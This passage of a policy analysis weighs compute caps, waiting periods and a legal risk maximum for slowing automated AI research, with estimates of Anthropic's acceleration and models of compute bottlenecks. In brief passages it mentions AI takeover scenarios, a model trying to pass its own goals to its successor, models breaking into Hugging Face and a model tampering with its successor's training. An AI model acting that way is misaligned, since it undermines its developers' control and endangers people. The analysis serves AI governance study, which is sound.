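2. If research passes a threshold, the government encourages companies to move compute and staff away from it. These resources could go to serving customers and building applications, or to making AI and society safer.

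The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would write the guidelines with advice from the companies and outside experts. The guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs and which ways of improving AI are less risky. IFP doesn't think current automation justifies such restrictions and isn't asking companies to commit to them now. It wants a plan in place before a crisis because it fears governments might otherwise respond with something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

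Most research would continue as before. IFP expects that even deliberately paced automated research could improve AI much faster than it improves today. Anthropic has already taken a voluntary step in this direction, though without a formal threshold. Parekh reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

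This approach avoids having to sort all research into safety and capabilities, since only the activities that pass a threshold have to shrink. But the overlap between the two still matters when the company decides where to move its resources. If it moves 10 units of compute from automated model design to a safety team working on reward models, some of that compute may still help to build a more capable successor. Using the compute to serve customers instead would avoid most of this problem, provided that the company didn't train on the results.

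IFP leaves open the most difficult choice, what the thresholds should measure. It suggests that pacing might apply to research above a certain speed, or to research on particular capabilities. Different measures of speed can give different results. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and according to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August. A threshold based on a developer's internal research could therefore take effect well before one based on public test results.

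Passing a threshold would also lead officials only to consider moving resources. They might spend weeks arguing while research continued at full speed, which is a serious weakness if the danger is sudden acceleration. A waiting period, by contrast, applies automatically to every new model it covers.

IFP's guidelines on human oversight could require a person to understand and approve each important change to how a model is trained, however old the AI that proposed it. Unlike a waiting period alone, this would keep people involved after the wait ended. The reviews themselves would also slow research, since human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

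## The case against fixed limits

A simple compute cap restricts a careful developer as much as a careless one. If one company keeps its research agents in a secure, well-monitored cluster and another lets its agents reach the internet, both get the same allowance. Copy limits and waiting periods have the same weakness, so some critics would prefer the law to limit danger directly. Others object that any limit on American companies helps China, and some researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion is close enough to justify a cap.

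### A legal maximum for risk

The AI Futures Project would eventually like to replace its own compute floors and nine-month rule with a legal maximum for risk. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The government appoints several outside organisations as risk assessors and gives them the same access to each frontier company that an employee has.
2. Each assessor estimates the chance that a company's work over a coming period, such as a month, will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
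3. The government combines the estimates into a weighted average, using the same weights for every company.
4. A company whose average is above the maximum has to slow down or make its work safer.

The estimates have to be predictions, because nobody could correct the rule after a catastrophe of this kind. They also have to cover everything the company does and stay accurate as its models and methods change rapidly.

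A risk limit would give a company near the limit a reason to invest in safety. Suppose the company could switch to a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much compute. Under a compute cap, switching would cut the research it could do by nine-tenths, but under a risk limit, switching might allow it to continue its research. The AI Futures Project expects that companies under a risk limit would also spend more on monitoring and put a named person in charge of withdrawing unsafe models.

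The difference is clearest when a developer catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor. Slower research would probably help, but the developer needs to stop using that model until a good safeguard is in place. A compute cap would let the developer keep running the model within its allowance, whereas competent assessors would immediately raise their risk estimates.

### From a 75% risk to 1% a month

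The AI Futures Project gives an example with invented figures. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years, and the assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75%. The risk limit reduces that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, the 40% averages roughly 1% per company per month.

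If three companies each run a 1% risk a month, the chance of getting through a month safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. The chance of getting through 17 months safely is about 60%, which gives the 40% risk in the example. By the same method, a 75% risk over 18 months is about 2.5% per company per month, so the scheme would have to cut each company's monthly risk by more than half to reach 1%.

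But slowing down also adds months in which something can go wrong. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months instead of 18, a steady monthly risk of 1% per company would add up to a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly average of about 0.6% per company. A regulator would therefore need to limit total risk as well as monthly risk. The AI Futures Project expects less risk early in the period and more later, so it would set the maximum for a single month above the average.

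Even 1% a month is a very high risk. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still thinks companies might find 1% extremely hard to achieve, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

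The group gives 40% as an example of a limit the United States might manage alone if other countries didn't regulate AI adequately. The government could tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China sped up.

### Who would judge the risk

Nobody yet produces the estimates that the scheme requires. METR has published a risk report based on access that companies gave it voluntarily, but the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

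Assessors would also need to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project considers a late sign, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, and an early one, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre. The late sign is easier to agree on, but governments might lose the power to intervene long before it appeared. The group prefers early signs, although they are vaguer.

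Companies would press the assessors to lower their estimates, and the group doubts that any institution could easily withstand this. Suppose the maximum allowed risk is 1% and three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The average is 1.5%, so the company has to change its plans. If it persuades the most worried assessor to accept 1%, the average falls to about 0.8% and the company can carry on. A government that wanted to punish a company could instead press assessors to raise their estimates. In either case, bias would be very hard to prove.

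A compute rule is less vulnerable to both kinds of pressure because auditors can compare each company's records with a fixed share. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators would more easily catch someone bribing an official to ignore forbidden research, since the company either used the chips for that research or didn't. People would still dispute what counts as safety research, but that question is narrower than the probability of a catastrophe.

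The group also worries that monthly estimates might give companies little reason to fund alignment research that takes years to produce results, and that the estimates might miss harm a company causes indirectly, for example when a less careful rival steals its model.

For these reasons the group would start with simpler rules. Amodei's outline for a federal law also combines the two approaches, with speed limits alongside risk assessments and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and this work could provide some of the access and experience that a risk limit would need.

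### The fear of losing to China

Like a compute cap, a risk limit may let Chinese companies catch up if it slows only American ones. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026) relays his remarks from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they build, but also stressed staying ahead of China.

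Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a slowdown would deprive the United States of both ways to win at AI: reaching superintelligence first, and making the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and developing countries' growing use of Chinese AI gives China influence over them. Amodei wants models to be tested before release and to have owners who can withdraw dangerous ones, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

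Leavy's point about open-weight models counts more against controls on release than against a compute cap, since a developer under a cap could still publish its models. But a customer floor could be a problem for a developer that gives its models away. People who download a model run it on their own chips, so the developer might struggle to use 70% of its compute for customers. The point about superintelligence applies to any limit that works, and its strength depends on how quickly China could catch up.

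### How long the American lead would last

In August the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months. A Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap for open-weight models at about four months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) thought the gap could reach nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output), as reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

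These estimates describe a race in which American companies are not deliberately slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. China's AI progress comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American work, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If American progress slowed, China would have less new work to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer would focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to reduce.

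The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is longer than the current lead because copying would become less useful. A cap that only slowed American research would preserve the lead for longer. If American progress continued at half the speed of China's, for example, China would need about two years. The competition objection is therefore weaker against a moderate cap than against a full stop. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it, although this assumes that American officials would notice in time.

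Racing ahead could be self-defeating because rivals might steal the models. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a hostile state, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing research while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, goes further, saying in an interview that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If China stole a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, he argues, American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is a good reason to give companies time to improve security, but a compute cap alone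 doesn't make them use the time that way.

### Using a compute advantage to pay for a cap

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, identifies compute as the most important American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips and agents can't speed up every part of research, so Parrack estimates that the American developer's research is perhaps 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models.

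The American developer could therefore match the Chinese developer's speed with about 29% of its usual research compute and use the rest for customers, safety and security. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

However, the AI Futures Project's floors would cut research compute by much more than this. Suppose both developers initially use 60% of their compute for research, and the floors cut the American developer's share to 5%. It would have about 30% as much research compute as its Chinese rival. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so the American developer would work at about half its rival's speed. The American compute advantage could offset a moderate cap, but under the full floors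 China would probably catch up unless it also slowed down or lost much of its access to American work.

More compute would also let the United States use more AI outside research. If China has one unit of compute and puts half into research, it has half a unit left. If the United States has nine units and puts the same amount into research, it has 8.5 left for the economy and defence, 17 times as much as China. Parrack considers whether China could weaken the American advantage by pooling its companies' compute, and whether export controls could fail.

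China might also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project hopes that American limits would encourage this, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. The Chinese experts in Qi's article already see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. Defending a cap as a way to protect the American lead may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

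### Doubts about a near-term intelligence explosion

Some researchers doubt that AI will soon improve itself fast enough to make a cap necessary. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed most about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, which might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance of this within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

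*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises several arguments on Erdil's side. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each gain in ability will speed up research by less than the one before. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further gain has cost more. Their economic model suggests that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

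The strongest evidence against fixed limits is METR's November study of Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Smith notes that the study relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Patel, whose argument Smith also quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI has improved quickly wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers. Patel thinks it can do this in AI research too, because a researcher can test whether a new method trains a better model.

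In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that agents can't yet run a research programme alone. But agents that can't write a good paper could still speed up a developer's research a great deal by testing thousands of small improvements.

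Erdil's forecasts have become less sceptical. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a 2025 podcast, he said some of his 2023 predictions had been too conservative, especially about mathematics. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he then expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. That milestone differs from full automation, but 2040 is only 14 years away.

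### What the sceptics would do instead

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI down can provide valuable time. They object to treating a slowdown as the main defence, because they expect people and organisations to limit how fast AI changes society. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

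They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and into reforming institutions so they can adapt. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend mainly on aligning models or restricting access to them. They also plan to test AI's research ability regularly, to get early warning of recursive self-improvement.

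This argument is strong for harms that depend on how widely people use AI, such as lost jobs, but weaker for accidents inside a developer. The models that broke into Hugging Face could do damage without any institution adopting them. Resilience would help here too, because better security at Hugging Face might have kept the models out. But resilience wouldn't stop a model from tampering with its successor's training.

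Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument for waiting, raised in Patel's debate, is that people don't yet understand what is at stake, so a pause now might achieve little. But Erdil agreed with Kokotajlo that even his own odds justify serious planning for how AI could transform the world. Both also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

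There is still a case for a limit at Erdil's odds. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk limit lowers the chance of takeover by 35 percentage points. If it did so only in a world with a software-only singularity, Erdil's 10–20% chance of one would make the overall reduction 3.5 to 7 points. At Kokotajlo's odds, the reduction would be more than 17 points. Erdil might estimate an even smaller reduction, because he and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well future AIs would treat people.

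Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Waiting for more evidence could fail if it arrives that year, but a severe cap imposed today could fail if it arrives later, because the United States might use up its lead, or voters might lose patience, years before the dangerous period begins.

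## How far a cap would slow AI progress

A rule that limits only AI agents can't slow research by more than the agents now speed it up. A cap on all research compute can slow research more, because the cap also takes chips away from human researchers.

### What AI help adds now

The best evidence on the current speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models.

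METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR rounds this to about twice as fast, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so more complex work may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

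The result surprised many people who follow the subject. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If AI help accounts for the whole doubling in the pace of progress, stopping all internal AI use today would halve that pace. If it accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, progress would fall from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times, a drop of 40%. With the same 80% share, the drop would be 18% if the true speed-up is 1.3 times and 53% if it is 3 times. In each case, a cap that leaves some agents running would slow progress less than a full stop.

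The 80% figure is disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but a developer also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI sped up its researchers, since they would have more ideas to test. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Stopping internal AI use entirely would then slow progress by less than a quarter. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

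### How much labour the agents supply

To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two reasons. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the search for better methods. That search also requires experiments, which limits how much extra labour can help.

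Suppose models used to improve by 2 units a year, with 1 unit from larger training runs and 1 from better methods. If that rate doubles to 4 and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must contribute 3. In the simplest model of research, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress therefore takes nine times as much labour.

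Cotra estimates the required increase at roughly four to nine times when the acceleration begins, and perhaps ten times now, because faster research has already used up many of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

If agents increase research labour tenfold, human researchers supply 1 unit of labour and agents supply 9. Stopping internal AI use entirely cuts labour from 10 units to 1, so progress in methods falls from 3 units a year to about 0.95. Total progress falls by slightly more than half, from 4 units a year to just under 2.

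Halving the agents has a much smaller effect. Labour falls from 10 units to 5.5, methods contribute about 2.2 units instead of 3, and total progress drops by about a fifth. The real loss would probably be even smaller, because a developer would cut its least useful agent work first.

A stop would slow progress less if the labour increase is smaller. In Anthropic's March poll, the median researcher guessed that AI made them four times as productive. In the same model, that would double the pace of progress in methods, and a full stop would slow total progress by a third. But in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what the poll question was and how long staff spent answering it. Kwa (2026) starts instead from the eightfold rise in code merged per day at Anthropic. If the new code is as good as the old, every model Kwa tried implies that coding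 agents alone more than doubled researchers' output.

### How agents and experiments combine

The square-root rule is one case of a more general formula, which economists call a production function:

F = (aL^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

F is total research effort, L is research labour (human and AI) and C is experiment compute. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r).

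If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a developer short of chips can compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers are soon left waiting for results. If it is exactly 1 and a = 0.5, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.

Suppose a = 0.5, C = 1, and a developer has 100 units of AI labour. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and research effort is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 30.3. If a rule cuts AI labour to 10 units, effort falls to 4.3, about a seventh of that. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the same cut lowers effort by only 8%, from 1.98 to 1.82.

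The next table adds the middle case, a tenfold cut in experiments alone, and a tenfold cut in both inputs:

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| AI labour cut tenfold | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Experiments cut tenfold | 0.20 | 3.2 | 26.6 |
| Both cut tenfold | 0.20 | 1 | 3.0 |

Cutting both inputs tenfold cuts effort tenfold, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. This is the strongest technical argument for capping all research compute, since the regulator doesn't need to know the elasticity. A cap on only one input could be nearly useless if the regulator guesses the elasticity wrong.

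A cap on agents alone would slow research most where a software-driven explosion is most plausible, which is reassuring. In such an explosion, AI labour would far outgrow the stock of chips. At an elasticity of 2, going from 10 to 100 units of AI labour multiplies research effort by seven, which could keep the explosion going. At 0.5, the same increase adds only 9%, and the explosion would probably stall for lack of chips even without a cap.

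However, this depends on AI labour already being abundant. If a developer starts with 1 unit of each input, its research effort is 1. Cutting labour tenfold reduces effort to 0.43 at an elasticity of 2, and to 0.18 at an elasticity of 0.5. The order reverses because a developer with complementary inputs and no spare labour loses most of the value of its experiments when labour is cut. Today's developers may be closer to this case than to the first one.

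A tenfold drop in research effort may also slow progress by less than tenfold, because large research teams duplicate one another's work. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, for example, a tenfold drop would slow it by a factor of about 3.2.

### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four developers. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. That gives only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

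Over this period the price of a FLOP fell steeply compared with researchers' wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

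Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so its price can rise even while a FLOP gets cheaper. The companies still kept shifting their spending towards compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

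The two estimates give very different predictions for an agent cap. With 100 units of AI labour and 1 unit of compute, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research effort nearly eightfold if the elasticity is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is quite different, with final training runs using only a tenth of research compute. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. But if the first model were right, adding training compute should not have changed the first estimate so much.

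Both authors also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the findings inconclusive. That paper suggests developers could run the missing experiment themselves by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

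### When a shortage of compute would bite

Without good data on AI research, people have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that at such a value, an explosion in AI progress driven only by software would stop before software became ten times as efficient.

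The production function shows why this value matters so much. If compute stays fixed and labour grows without limit, an elasticity below 1 sets a maximum speed for research. With equal weights, the maximum is 2 raised to the power −1/r:

| Elasticity | r | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
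| 1 | 0 | No maximum |

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the low values are implausible for AI. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he asks how fast algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today using existing chips. He finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up would be below 10 times, and doubts that it would be below 30. The researchers could design far better experiments, test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early and optimise every piece of software. A washing machine factory has few comparable ways to get more from its equipment.

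He also questions whether the manufacturing evidence applies to an intelligence explosion. The factories studied varied their ratio of labour to capital by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that research would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one.

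Studies over longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies invent new ways of working when they have plenty of labour. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

Better algorithms could also ease the bottleneck, since a developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter for progress. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

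Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, compute would hold research back only after AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

If he is right, a cap on agents alone would have a moderate effect. In the earlier example, cutting AI labour from 100 units to 10 would reduce research effort by a factor of 2.2 at r = −0.2 and 3.2 at r = 0. At Epoch AI's preferred value of r, the factor would be about 1.6.

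The newest evidence slightly favours Davidson. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at the right ones. Tadepalli's argument also suggests that experiments still matter a great deal, since Anthropic's researchers would have needed more compute as they became faster.

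### Whether ideas get harder to find fast enough

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, an explosion could stall because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson on automating AI research as evidence that, when AI isn't doing the research, past improvements don't make new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate by itself. Once AI does the research, each improvement also provides more or better researchers. Davidson thinks the returns to research are then comfortably high enough for an explosion, unless a lack of compute prevents it.

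Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They cite staff growth of two to three times a year at frontier developers and growth in chips of about 3.3 times a year, so the estimates here assume that research effort triples annually. The available figures for efficiency growth then give a wide range of returns. One study found that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which gives a return of 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Another study puts the improvement across all of a developer's methods at ten times a year, which gives a return of about 2.1.

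Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could accelerate on its own if each extra point a model scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents.

This calculation assumes a return to research of about 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, research becomes about one and a half times as productive, which is not enough to make the next doubling come sooner. If each point raises it by 15%, productivity nearly doubles, and the loop can roughly sustain itself.

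On these numbers, a cap today would slow AI-assisted progress that is close to accelerating on its own but isn't yet doing so. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising, and in a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose". They considered possible shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

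The acceleration could also be mostly limited to tasks with checkable results. In that case, a cap would mainly slow progress in coding and mathematics, and METR's estimate for well-specified tasks would overstate the effect on other abilities.

### How a developer would adapt

A developer under a cap would try to get more research out of each chip. Davidson's reasons for doubting the compute bottleneck also describe ways to reduce the effect of a cap on experiments.

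The simplest way to adapt to a cap is to test ideas on smaller models. A developer with a tenth of its former experiment compute could shrink each trial model until the trial used a tenth as much compute, and run as many trials as before. The results would be a less accurate guide to large models, because methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one, and others help only at scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier but only 1.5 at small scale. A developer limited to small experiments might miss much of the extra improvement found at the frontier.

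Internal AI could also stop bad experiments sooner. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments that each use 1 unit of compute, and 80 of them are clearly failing a quarter of the way through. Stopping those 80 at that point would reduce the total from 100 units to 40, so the team could take a 2.5-fold cut in compute without losing any useful results. Developers already have reasons to stop failing runs early, and a developer that already does so would gain much less.

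Choosing better experiments takes judgement, the area where Anthropic's models remain weakest compared with its researchers. A cap might therefore make good human researchers more valuable. Agents could contribute more by making the training code faster, because progress there is easy to check. But some of these gains are limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast.

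The developer can also move chips between agents and experiments. How much this helps depends heavily on the rule. Suppose a developer splits its research compute evenly between the two, its agents supply nine-tenths of its research labour, and labour and experiments matter equally at today's levels. These numbers are invented, apart from Cotra's tenfold increase in labour. The table gives the remaining research effort as a percentage of today's:

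| Rule | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, with their chips moved to experiments | 19% | 45% | 75% |
| Agents cut tenfold, with freed chips idle | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Agents cut tenfold, with freed chips moved to experiments | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| All research compute cut 3.3-fold | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| All research compute cut tenfold | 13% | 14% | 14% |

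In the middle case, moving the freed chips reduces the loss of research effort under an agent cap from 56% to 40%. Under a cap on all research compute, the developer could still shift its mix towards experiments, because its human researchers don't count towards the cap. In the middle case, this would raise its research effort after a tenfold cut only from 14% to 15%.

Banning agents can also slow research less than capping all research compute. At an elasticity of 1, banning agents and giving their chips to experiments has the same effect as cutting all research compute by a factor of about 2.4. If agents used only a sixth of research compute, a ban would free fewer chips, and the equivalent cap would be a 3.2-fold cut. But at an elasticity of 0.5, the ban slows research much more than the 3.3-fold cut. The results for 0.5 and 2 are rougher than those for 1 because Cotra's tenfold figure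 already assumes an elasticity of 1.

The most important number missing from this calculation is the share of research spending that goes to agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. If a developer spends its money well, this share also indicates how much a small cut in agent use would reduce research effort. For example, if agents account for 10% of research spending, cutting their use by a tenth should reduce research effort by about 1%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate compute, which could provide the share if the figures list agents separately.

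### What the proposed caps would do

A 3.3-fold cut is the size of Dean and Larsen's example, and the AI Futures Project's floors imply a 6-fold or 12-fold cut, depending on the leak from safety research. Parrack's figures imply a gentler rule than the table above: the square root of compute. Applying both rules to the proposed cuts gives the following speeds for research on better methods:

| Cut in capabilities compute | Equal weights, elasticity 1 | Square root of compute |
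|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (Dean and Larsen's example) | 34% of today's speed | 55% |
| 6-fold (AI Futures Project, with the assumed leak) | 20% | 41% |
| 12-fold (AI Futures Project, no leak) | 12% | 29% |

Even the gentler rule would nearly halve the speed of this research in Dean and Larsen's example. If METR's estimate is right, a full stop on agents would slow it by a comparable amount. The floors would slow it much more.

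These figures exclude final training runs, which count toward the same cap. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, so a developer that had to make its next run six times smaller would lose a little over a year of that growth. It could avoid this by keeping the run at full size and cutting experiments more. If a final run normally takes 6 of 60 units of research compute and a cap allows only 20, a full-size run would leave 14 units for everything else, down from 54, a cut of nearly fourfold. Most of the slowdown would then appear in later models.

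## Whether the slowdown comes at the right time and lasts

A cap could delay AI progress by a year in total and still add only a few weeks to the period when AI becomes dangerous. It could also lose much of its effect within a few years, as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

### Why a later month can be worth more

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues for slowing down gradually because preparation achieves the most in the critical window just before dangerous capabilities arrive. During this window, researchers can build "model organisms" of the danger, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular flaw. For unemployment, the window may open when the first jobs disappear, because voters and lawmakers then have a reason to act.

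By this argument, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have come too early. Researchers would have spent it studying GPT-4, which was far too weak an agent to break out of a sandbox.

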